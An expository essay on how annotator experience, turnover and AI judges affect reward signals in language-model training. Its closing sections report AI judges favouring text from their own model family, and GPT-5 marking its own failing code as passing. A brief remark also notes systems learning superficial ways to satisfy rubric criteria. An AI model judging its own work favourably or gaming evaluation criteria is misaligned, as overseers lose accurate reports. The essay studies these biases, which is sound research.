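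The 2022 paper adds data from 1,329 US markers, who gave nearly 645,000 scores to answers that experts had already scored. Markers who had worked on nine or more scoring projects were no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four. Differences between markers explained only about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 22 percent for differences between the students' answers. All the markers had trained on the questions and passed a qualifying test, and those who did better on the test were slightly more accurate afterwards. So training and screening may have brought newcomers close to the veterans' level, at least for short answers worth up to two points.

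Some newcomers start out worse. *Changes in the severity of marking* covers England's 2008 writing test for pupils of about 14. At the first check on the shorter writing task, new markers gave on average 0.9 of a mark less than the experts, and experienced markers gave 0.4 less. By the fifth check, the new markers had become half a mark more generous and the experienced ones a quarter of a mark, so both groups were closer to the experts. The longer task showed no such change. Leckie and Baird may have used the same data, so the two studies should not count as separate confirmation. The markers also knew they could lose their jobs if they did badly on the checks.

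Studies in other fields also suggest that raters learn quickly. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers who scored speaking tests and found that training brought their scores closer to the reference scores, while further experience appeared to have little effect on their scoring patterns. In *The Irvine, Beatties, and Bresnahan (IBB) Forelimb Recovery Scale*, a study of how people score animals' movements, experienced raters were more accurate and consistent, but novices could learn to identify the relevant movements within a day. If most of the learning happens this early, the case for avoiding very short contracts is much stronger than the case for keeping people for years.

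Long service doesn't necessarily make judgments worse. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed clinicians who had to recertify on a rating scale. The average correlation between their total scores and the expert standard was 0.990 at the start and 0.986 three years later. But the number of clinicians fell from 315 to 193, and those who stayed may have been the better raters. Regular calibration doesn't always prevent drift, since raters of medical images in *Evaluation of arthroscopy and macroscopic scoring* drifted even though they had calibrated immediately before each session.

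Across a whole testing programme, the changes can be small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that markers of some essay traits became harsher from 2016 to 2018, while markers of others became more lenient. The estimated total effect was less than one point on tests with a range of at least 432 points. The publisher, Measurement Incorporated, is a scoring company describing research by its own staff. The result is reassuring about total scores, which combine many questions, but less so about any single trait.

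### Experience and regular contact

The longest record comes from Finland's national test of spoken Finnish as a second language. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, analysed 45 rating sessions from 2009 to 2019, with 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, by an amount that depended on the type of experience.

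Extra leniency affects judgments of single answers more than comparisons between answers. If an annotator becomes equally generous towards both answers in a pair, the choice between them stays the same, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between their scores. But if the same annotator decides whether single answers are acceptable, more of them will pass. A company's safety labels could therefore become more permissive while its comparisons showed no change.

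Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou also found that raters who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent. Similarly, Lamprianou found that among 18 raters of an English writing exam, those who had disengaged from the community of raters were more likely to give unreliable ratings, whatever their past experience. Raters who skip sessions may also be less committed, so absence itself may not cause the inconsistency. If it does, total service is a poor guide to reliability. Someone who joined five years ago and has just returned from a long break may be less reliable than someone who joined last spring and has worked every week since.

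In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the same three people labelled eight batches of tweets and agreed less as they went on, the opposite of what the case for retention predicts. Timing may explain the decline, because they had also stopped working at the same time. Their labels for a tweet were less than a day apart on average in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the seventh, which the paper attributes to academic pressure. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and about 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The gap could also reflect other differences between the batches, such as harder tweets or tired annotators.

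### When evaluators get better at the wrong thing

Companies can easily measure speed and consistency without knowing which answers are right, and both can improve while annotators' preferences drift from those of users. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a short answer to a long one. New annotators choose the short answer at the same rate, so two of them agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). After a year of checking answers for completeness, annotators choose the long answer 80 percent of the time. Two of them now agree 68 percent of the time, and they work faster because they apply a simple rule.

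By the same arithmetic, each annotator would also be more consistent over time. But the short answer's reward relative to the long one would have fallen from about +0.41 to −1.39, so even with a faster, more consistent pool, the company would train its model to write the long answers that most users don't want.

Evaluators who regularly discuss their work can come to share a misunderstanding as well as a correct definition. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired two small groups for ten weeks to label online comments for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage. The groups discussed difficult examples every week and saw figures on their performance. They agreed more than annotators usually do when they work alone, but Schmer-Galunder and colleagues warn that agreement does not show whether the labels capture the intended concept.

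Feedback can have a similar effect without discussion between all the raters. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) gave team leaders information about essay raters to pass on, and the raters drifted towards the mean, which is an improvement only if the mean is a good standard.

Confidence is not a reliable sign of quality either. The annotators in the social influence study grew more confident, but by the end they also found the work more demanding and rated their own performance lower. In *Beyond literacy and competency*, a study of 23 people who rated Finnish writing tests, raters' uncertainty did not decrease with experience and was unrelated to their consistency or severity. A company that gave more weight to its most confident veterans might not improve its evaluations.

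Experience may also change what evaluators look for. In interviews for *Puhetta arvioinnista*, a study of 18 raters of the Finnish language tests, experienced raters appeared to take a more holistic view of language than they had in their first years. For exam raters, that change could well reflect expertise. An annotator who came to value a chatbot answer's overall structure over a quick reply might also be using expertise, or might be losing touch with users who only want a simple fact, such as how long to boil an egg.

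To tell these apart, a company needs a standard from outside the pool. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions, so their choices were real users' preferences, though unsteady ones. A company could show pairs of these answers to new and veteran annotators, give both groups the same background information, and see which group better predicts what the users chose. It could also give both groups answers with known factual errors and count how many they catch. Veterans might well catch more errors but predict preferences less accurately, which would be a good reason to keep them for checking facts and use newer annotators for judging preferences.

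## The case that turnover makes reward signals unstable

In 2025 and 2026, companies often couldn't choose between keeping and rotating their evaluators because they didn't control who stayed. Clients cancelled projects, a vendor failed and a platform closed. Each of these events can change the average taste that the reward model learns, and training can then turn a small change into a large one in what the language model writes.

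### A workforce that changes without warning

Mechanical Turk, where Hata and colleagues found workers who stayed reliable for months, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported the planned closure about a month earlier. The marketplace once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Krista Pawloski, who started there in 2008, writes in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an article for the magazine In These Times, that Outlier, Appen, Mercor and other platforms had been taking a growing share of its business, and that Amazon removed some workers every few months without explanation.

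A client can also lose every annotator a vendor supplied at the same time if the vendor closes. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that the annotation firm Sama was winding down.

More often, a single project ends. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took a job through Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing ideal answers, and listing what made each answer ideal. Managers never said whose model the work was for. Work stopped two days later, and after a few more days a supervisor announced that the project was over. Mercor soon offered Katya a different job rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, with an induction session 45 minutes after she signed the contract.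 Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

The people in these pools have also changed. According to 科技迷M, AI companies worried about chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable, so they began paying professionals to define good work in their fields. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that some platforms now offer such people $100 an hour or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with side jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The work is probably a stopgap for many of them, so they may leave as soon as they find something better.

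Other contractors lose their jobs for using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes projects for OpenAI that can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor says it removes people as soon as it confirms they used AI. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Experienced contractors also work fast, so reviewers may remove some good ones by mistake.

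These dismissals could change a pool's average preference. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers half the time, but a fifth of the labels secretly come from a chatbot that chooses it 80 percent of the time. The pool then chooses the longer answer 56 percent of the time, and dismissing the people who use the chatbot returns the figure to 50 percent. The share of such labels in current pools is unknown, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study in which up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI for their tasks.

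One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they had sometimes chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, and the arithmetic supports that view. If 299 annotators prefer the better answer 73 percent of the time and one saboteur reverses that preference, the average falls only to 72.8 percent. In a large pool, a change that affects many annotators in the same direction matters much more than one odd annotator.

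None of these accounts gives a turnover rate for any pool, so outsiders don't know how often a company replaces, say, half its annotators between two rounds of training.

### From a new pool to a new reward

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers, one longer than the other. The existing annotators choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time. The company then replaces half of them with people who have no preference about length and choose the longer answer 50 percent of the time. If the remaining and new annotators judge the same number of pairs, the pooled rate falls to 55 percent.

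The reward model turns that rate into a difference in reward. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives

r(long) − r(short) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the pool chooses the longer answer. The right-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. At 60 percent the odds are 1.5 to 1, which gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.405. At 55 percent they are about 1.22 to 1, and the bonus is 0.201. So the bonus has halved, although nobody has changed their mind.

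Real annotators pass on a preference for length to the models they help train. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI team trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found that the models learned to write longer summaries. After the team adjusted for length, annotators still preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65 percent of the time, down about 5 points.

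How much turnover changes the reward depends partly on whether the company keeps training on old labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. If a company did this over ten equal rounds and replaced half its annotators just before the last one, the pooled rate would fall only from 60 to 59.5 percent, and the bonus from 0.405 to 0.385. If it trained only on the latest round, the reward would reflect the whole change at once.

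Keeping old labels gives less protection when the model has changed. If the newest version has started ending its answers with a joke, the annotators who left may never have judged such an ending. The reward model then has to learn to score these endings mostly from the annotators who remain.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison. Where they had enough labels, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Voting removes some random mistakes, but it strengthens any preference that the voters share. With three independent voters, the rates of 60 and 55 percent become 64.8 and 57.5 percent. The bonus now falls from 0.610 to 0.301, a bigger drop than before.

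### Why training magnifies the change

The system being trained doesn't simply maximise the reward. Engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from its starting point, so what it maximises on average, in the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the system now gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability at the start. β sets the strength of the penalty, as λ did in the example about strained annotators. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3β. Researchers call this KL-regularised training because the logarithm's average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

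Imagine that the system can give only two answers to a prompt, a long one and a short one. Training shifts probability towards whichever has the higher R. As the long answer becomes more common its penalty grows, while the short answer becomes rarer and its penalty shrinks. The shift stops when the two values of R are equal:

r(long) − β ln[π(long) / π₀(long)] = r(short) − β ln[π(short) / π₀(short)]

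Rearranging this gives the system's final odds:

π(long) / π(short) = [π₀(long) / π₀(short)] × e^([r(long) − r(short)] / β)

So training multiplies the starting odds by e^(bonus/β). With β = 0.1, the original annotators' bonus of 0.405 multiplies the odds by about 58, and the mixed pool's bonus of 0.201 multiplies them by about 7.

The bonus is the logarithm of the annotators' odds, so the multiplier is those odds raised to the power 1/β. With annotators' odds of 1.5, the system would multiply its starting odds by 1.5 at β = 1, but by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, at β = 0.1. A mild preference among annotators can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

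If the starting system gave the long answer 10 percent of the time, training on the original pool's labels would raise that to about 87 percent, but training on the mixed pool's labels would raise it only to about 45 percent. Users would see the model go from usually writing long answers to favouring short ones, and engineers might spend weeks looking for the cause in their code.

The result depends heavily on β. Stiennon and colleagues used values between 0.05 and 0.35. The two multipliers would be about 3.2 and 1.8 at 0.35, but about 3,300 and 55 at 0.05, the value used for their final models. They also found that, with the same reward model and starting point, weakening the penalty by lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 increased the KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then to 19.0.

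These multipliers describe training that reaches its theoretical optimum with a reward model that has learned the bonus exactly. Real training may stop well short of that, and a real reward model may miss a preference as slight as 55 percent. The effect also matters mainly when the two answers are close in quality. If the short answer is so much better that people without a preference about length would choose it four times out of five, the trained system will almost never give the long one, whichever pool the company uses.

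The example also doesn't show that turnover makes models worse. The two answers were equally good, so the newcomers' 50 percent is fairer than the original annotators' 60 percent.

### Evidence that models depend on their annotators

The arithmetic shows what could happen if new annotators have different tastes. Researchers can check whether models actually depend on particular annotators by training them on some annotators' work and testing them on others'.

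Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether BERT, an early language model, could handle examples from workers whose writing it hadn't been trained on. They used three datasets written largely by crowd workers, who had supplied, for instance, the questions and wrong options for a science quiz called OpenBookQA. In each trial, the researchers held back everything written by five of the less productive workers, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on what they had held back. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was always lower than when they held back questions at random, by between 12 and 23 percentage points. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the trials, by up to about 10 points in one and 5 in the other.

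Geva and colleagues also tested whether some workers simply wrote harder questions. They kept all the questions by one of the most productive workers out of the training set, then moved 10 to 30 percent of them in while keeping the set's size constant. In OpenBookQA and a second quiz dataset, CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. The model had therefore struggled because it had not seen how that worker wrote, rather than because the questions were especially hard.

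The third dataset, in which people wrote sentences that followed from or contradicted another sentence, showed little change. It had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, compared with 84 writers and about 5,500 examples in OpenBookQA, where one person had written 24 percent of the questions. Geva and colleagues suggest that more data from a wider range of writers made the model more robust. By that reasoning, newcomers would pose the greatest risk in a small pool with a few dominant contributors.

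But these workers wrote the examples, while most annotators only choose between model-written answers, which leaves no writing style of their own for a model to learn. The study is therefore more relevant to people who write ideal answers, as Katya did in her first job, and to red-teamers, who write attacks. BERT is also tiny by current standards, so a modern reward model may depend less on such cues.

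Replacements may also be less able than the people they replace. The later recruits in *What's Mine becomes Yours* seemed less able than the earlier ones, even though the researchers spread the work over only six days. This probably did little damage to the published labels, since the researchers excluded people who failed the quality checks. Only about half of those who finished the training passed it. Good screening can therefore protect a company from weak recruits, but the company then has to find and train twice as many people as it needs. Screening wouldn't catch capable newcomers with different tastes.

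Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which the model learned the annotators' standard. In an earlier summarisation project, annotators agreed poorly with the researchers and preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original. The trained model copied a great deal, and the researchers thought its summaries fairly poor, although the annotators rated them highly. For the 2020 project, the team trained annotators more closely and monitored their agreement with the researchers throughout. The new models did much better by the researchers' standard, but they were also larger and the team had changed the training method, so better annotation can't explain all of the improvement.

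### The flipped harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various prompts. When they removed inconsistent annotators, 18.6 percent of the harm verdicts flipped.

Ghafouri and colleagues first grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They counted annotators as consistent if their ratings varied little within a theme. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if a majority rated it above 50. Drawing from only the more consistent half of the annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. They don't explain how the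 18.6 percent figure follows from these counts.

The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average, so removing the less consistent half would raise the whole pool's average by about half that, or 6.6 points. A company that dismissed people for inconsistency might therefore make its safety labels stricter without meaning to. It couldn't easily correct this by hiring new people of the same age, education or politics, because none of the traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined predicted consistency to any useful degree.

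However, this measure of consistency works best when prompts on the same theme deserve similar ratings, and often they don't. A rater who sees a clear difference between asking how to help a friend who self-harms and asking for ways to self-harm may look inconsistent, while one who rates both as dangerous looks consistent. Filtering by consistency could therefore remove some of the more careful raters.

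Ordinary turnover wouldn't act like this filter unless drop-out were selective, so the 18.6 percent is best read as a reason for companies to be careful about which people they remove. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate. Most of their other attempts to filter the data made it less accurate. At least in that project, having more labels seems to have mattered more than having exactly the right annotators.

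### Evidence that annotators are interchangeable

Tests on people who judged texts instead of writing them are more reassuring. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a version of BERT to predict individual annotators' labels, including labels from five datasets with more than 50 annotators each. They tested it first on new labels from people in the training set, then on labels from people outside it.

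In four of the five datasets, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. One of the four is fairly close to preference annotation. In it, 1,059 people compared pairs of texts and said which was funnier, and accuracy was 54.3 percent in both tests. Taste in humour is very personal, so this counts against the idea that a model trained on one group's choices must do badly with another's. In the fifth dataset, on whether texts sounded positive or negative, accuracy fell from 47.1 to 43.9 percent.

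Deng and colleagues also built models that learned each annotator's habits. On the positive-or-negative texts, learning these habits raised accuracy from 47.1 to 64.6 percent for familiar annotators. For new annotators, accuracy was only 37.9 percent, lower than with the model that ignored who the annotators were. So a company that tailors its reward model to individual annotators may gain accuracy now and lose more of it when those people leave.

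*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, tested how well reward models predict the choices of annotators they weren't trained on. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators and split them into five groups. It trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6 percent of the time.

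That is a small drop, and the remaining accuracy is good given that the training annotators agreed with each other only 72.6 percent of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of an annotator it had not been trained on almost as well as another annotator would have. This would not have been possible if annotators had wildly different tastes.

But an average can hide a systematic difference. In the example about length, a reward model that always predicts the longer of two equal answers is right 60 percent of the time for the original annotators and 50 percent for the newcomers. If such pairs made up 28 percent of the comparisons and the model predicted both groups equally well on the rest, overall accuracy would fall by 2.8 points, the same drop that OpenAI measured. There is no sign that length explains the real drop, which may just reflect individual quirks. Still, a loss this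 small doesn't rule out a change in annotators' preferences large enough to alter the trained model.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of annotators who had produced none of the training data. They came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the training annotators did. This is good evidence that the improvement was real, but the largest version of InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in about 85 percent of comparisons, a gap so large that almost any reasonable pool would have noticed it. A company choosing between two versions of a modern chatbot is usually comparing models much closer in quality.

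### The "labeler drift" check

Stiennon and colleagues looked for changes in their annotators during their 2020 project. They realised that hiring new people, or giving existing ones more practice, might gradually change the criteria people used, and called this "labeler drift". In most batches of work, they included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained without human feedback. If annotators began to prefer one kind more or less often, their standard had probably changed. The team generally found that this preference rate stayed "relatively constant, within noise".

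This is some of the most direct evidence because it covers both turnover and growing experience in a real AI project. It suggests that a company can hire people over time without an obvious change in the evaluators' overall standard. But Stiennon and colleagues don't publish the rates or say how large the noise was. A team needs about 1,500 comparisons in each of two batches to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 55 percent between them. Their training data include 12,779 comparisons between the human-written summaries and those of a single model, so they probably had enough to notice a lasting change of that size, but not necessarily one between two consecutive batches.

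A single rate can also hide changes in particular preferences. If the two kinds of summary are about equally long, annotators could come to care much more about length without changing how often they chose either kind. A company would need several such checks, each aimed at a different feature, and could use anchor items for this.

The project also had unusually close management. The team answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls. It paid by the hour, kept good annotators until the project ended and dismissed the weakest. The check therefore shows that a well-run pool can stay stable, but it is much weaker evidence about contractors who start work 45 minutes after signing up and never learn who the client is.

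### New people from the same source, or a new source

All these tests compare people who were hired and instructed in much the same way. The fifth of annotators that Ouyang and colleagues held out had passed the same screening test as everyone else, followed the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room. Comparing them with the rest can show how much individuals differ within one hiring process, but not what happens when that process changes.

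Suppose the screening test favoured people who like thorough answers, so that every annotator who passed chose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on any four of the five groups would predict the fifth group's choices well. The held-out test would therefore show no problem, but the company would learn nothing from it about a vendor whose annotators choose the longer answer 50 percent of the time.

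A large pool protects the average against ordinary turnover, but not against recruiting from a source with a different average. When a company replaces half of a pool of N people with others from the same source, the pool's average typically changes by about s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of individual tastes. If s is 10 percentage points, the typical change is about 1.6 points in a pool of 40, the size of OpenAI's in 2022, but only 0.1 points in a pool of 10,000. If the new people instead come from a source whose average is 10 points lower, replacing half the pool lowers its average by 5 points, whatever the pool's size.

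Recruiting annotators from a different country could bring such a difference, because their ideas about politeness, directness or good English may differ. Of the 21 annotators who answered an optional survey in the 2020 summarisation project, 45 percent were American and 30 percent Filipino. If one vendor had supplied most of the Americans and another most of the Filipinos, dropping either vendor would have suddenly changed the mix of nationalities. OpenAI's held-out annotators came from the same vendors as the others, so they can't show whether such a change would have mattered.

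When a company brings in experts, a change in the labels may be what it is paying for. A lawyer on $100 an hour may reject an answer that cites a nonexistent case, even though a general annotator liked it. The lawyer may also prefer cautious, heavily qualified prose that most users would find tiresome. The reward model learns both preferences, and a rise or fall in the agreement rate won't distinguish one from the other.

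To see what a new source of annotators has changed, a company can have the old and new groups judge the same pairs, train a reward model on each group's choices, and compare the answers each model scores highest. This is easy while both groups are at work but impossible once the old group has gone, so a company that gets a month's notice from a platform, or none from a vendor, may never find out how much of the change in its next model came from the change in annotators.

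## The case for handing the judging to AI models

A company that keeps losing annotators could replace them with a language model that picks the better of two answers, then train its system on those choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, early studies found that RLAIF does about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and costs much less. In a well-known version called Constitutional AI, the designers write down principles and a model applies them.

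People who favour AI judges argue that tenure and turnover stop mattering when a model does the judging. A fixed model doesn't leave the pool, and it judges its ten-thousandth pair under the same conditions as its first unless engineers show it earlier items. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that AI evaluators are usually more consistent than people, whose judgments can vary with fatigue.

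AI judges are also cheap enough to redo old judgments. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, puts the cost of one call to a strong judge at about $0.0016 for a short item, so 10,000 calls cost about $16. An annotator comparing 60 pairs a day needs eight months to make 10,000 comparisons. If a company changes its guidelines, it can rescore last year's answers overnight, even if everyone who first judged them has left.

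But a model that judges consistently can repeat the same mistakes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that people often describe human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias", and calls AI feedback the opposite. That description understates the bias in human pools, whose members can share biases too. Still, when one model supplies every label, there are no other evaluators with different biases to offset its own.

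### How a judge model works

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes the prompts given to its judges. For a comparison, the prompt contains a user's conversation, two responses labelled A and B, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as containing no commas. The prompt tells the judge to consider every criterion and answer that A is better, B is better or the two are tied. For rubric-based grading, the judge gets one response and one criterion, and returns "true" or "false".

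Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two runs produced different winners. Many judges need this precaution because they favour whichever response comes first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of openly available models and found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. The figure for Google's Gemma 2 was 78.8 percent. Random choice can't explain rates above 50 percent, because a judge that picked at random would change its verdict only half the time.

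Stronger judges are less affected by order. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that reversing the order changed 32 percent of verdicts for the smallest judge they tested, but only 12 to 15 percent for judges from the Chinese company MiniMax.

The worked examples that engineers often include in the prompt also affect the judge's verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied how many of those examples had the verdict "yes". When most did, the judge accepted many more answers, which raised measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 percentage points even though the answers were the same. An equal skew towards "no" had no comparable effect. A company that wants its judge to stay the same therefore has to fix the prompt, examples and settings as well as the model.

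A company also cannot create a pool by asking one model many times. Yang and colleagues found that using the majority of five votes instead of one vote raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on difficult comparisons only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes.

### When the judge stays the same

An AI judge that isn't retrained applies the same standard even as the answers it judges change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Their main test used mathematics problems with known solutions and paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. Every judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Retraining on such answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the retrained judges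 did about as well on the older answers as the original judges had.

Rubrics can go out of date too. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that as a system improves, more of its answers meet every criterion, so the rubric no longer separates good answers from better ones. The system may also learn superficial ways to satisfy the criteria. *EvoLM* (2026) compared two rubric-writing models, one frozen after training and one that kept training alongside the system. The system scored 69.3 percent when trained with the changing rubric writer and 68.3 percent with the frozen one. The gain is small, but the frozen model had done better on a fixed test of rubric quality, so such a test may not show which judge is more useful in training.

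There are good reasons to freeze a judge for a while. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training chemistry models, froze its judge because a shifting reward can destabilise training. Freezing the judge also meant that any improvement had to come from the system and not from a change in the judge. A company could get much of this benefit by freezing the judge during each training run and updating it between runs.

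Frozen judges also miss changes in what people want. A judge frozen before readers began to associate "delve" with AI writing might keep approving the word long after users had tired of it, while new annotators would bring current tastes with them.

### When the judge changes

Upgrading an AI judge replaces the whole evaluator pool at once, and the company using it doesn't always choose when. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 977 Brazilian student essays. Partway through the study, the provider of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, classed it as a legacy model and cut off access. A company relying on that judge would have been in much the same position as one whose annotation vendor had closed.

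All five version changes in the study shifted the average mark for the same essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 45 points more than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 then gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. Llama 4 Maverick gave 71 points less than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 19 points less than Opus 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two exams could conclude that its pupils' writing had got much worse.

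Companies often choose an AI judge by how well its scores correlate with human ones, but that check would not have revealed how far apart these judges were. All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, although the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. Trained people differ much less. On a set of English essays, two human markers differed on average by about 1 percent of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient of 11 AI judges differed by 15 to 33 percent. Comparing the extremes of a large group with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much. Swapping one AI judge for another may therefore change the standard far more than replacing one trained marker.

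If a new judge scored every answer lower by the same amount, it would still make the same choices between pairs, as would a human annotator who became uniformly stricter. But new versions also rank answers differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three judges scored the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93 percent of the proposals, even though it wrote specific comments about each.

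Upgrading the AI judge to a new version replaced 37 to 59 percent of the proposals in its top 30 percent, depending on the judge. Part of this was noise, since the same version also chose a somewhat different group when it scored the proposals again. The upgrades added 12 to 35 percentage points of change beyond that noise.

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Qwen's shift contradicts it, but GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 proposals, so a company can't predict from the release date whether a new judge will be stricter. They recommend about 200 trial judgments before switching judges. If only the average has moved, the company can adjust the scores. If the ranking has changed, no adjustment will restore it, so the company should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. It shouldn't use a judge that gives nearly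 everything the same score.

Some upgrades make little measurable difference. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases on three sets of paired answers and found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine tests. But equally accurate judges can still make different choices. Two judges that are each right 80 percent of the time can disagree on as many as 40 percent of pairs if they never err on the same pair, and a reward model trained on one judge's choices could then differ considerably from one trained on the other's.

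One clear advantage of AI judges over people is that a company can run the old and new versions on the same items in an afternoon, as long as the provider keeps the old version available.

### Preference for familiar text

Companies also have to consider whether a judge is related to the models it evaluates. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. A Qwen judge might favour Qwen answers simply because they are good, so the researchers compared how the same answers fared with different judges. Qwen answers received 62.0 percent of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adding blind human verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the effect, though the two human annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

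One possible reason is that judges favour text that is predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and the average logarithm of those probabilities measures how predictable a text is to that model. Answers from the judge's own family were more predictable, averaging −0.69 compared with −1.38 for the others. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 50 and 25 percent per token.

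Awuni and colleagues then checked how much of the preference was associated with predictability. After they controlled for quality, style and length, an answer from the judge's own family had about 1.35 times the odds of support (a coefficient of 0.299). When they also controlled for predictability, the coefficient fell by 61 percent to 0.116, or about 1.12 times the odds. This doesn't prove that predictability caused 61 percent of the preference, because something else about same-family answers could make them both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

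Pombal and colleagues studied the narrower problem of judges favouring their own answers, and found that precise criteria don't prevent it. In one experiment, 12 models judged whether computer code passed tests, which the researchers could check by running the code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed if it had written the code itself. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely misjudged other models' code. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the ratio to about 4. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two judges.

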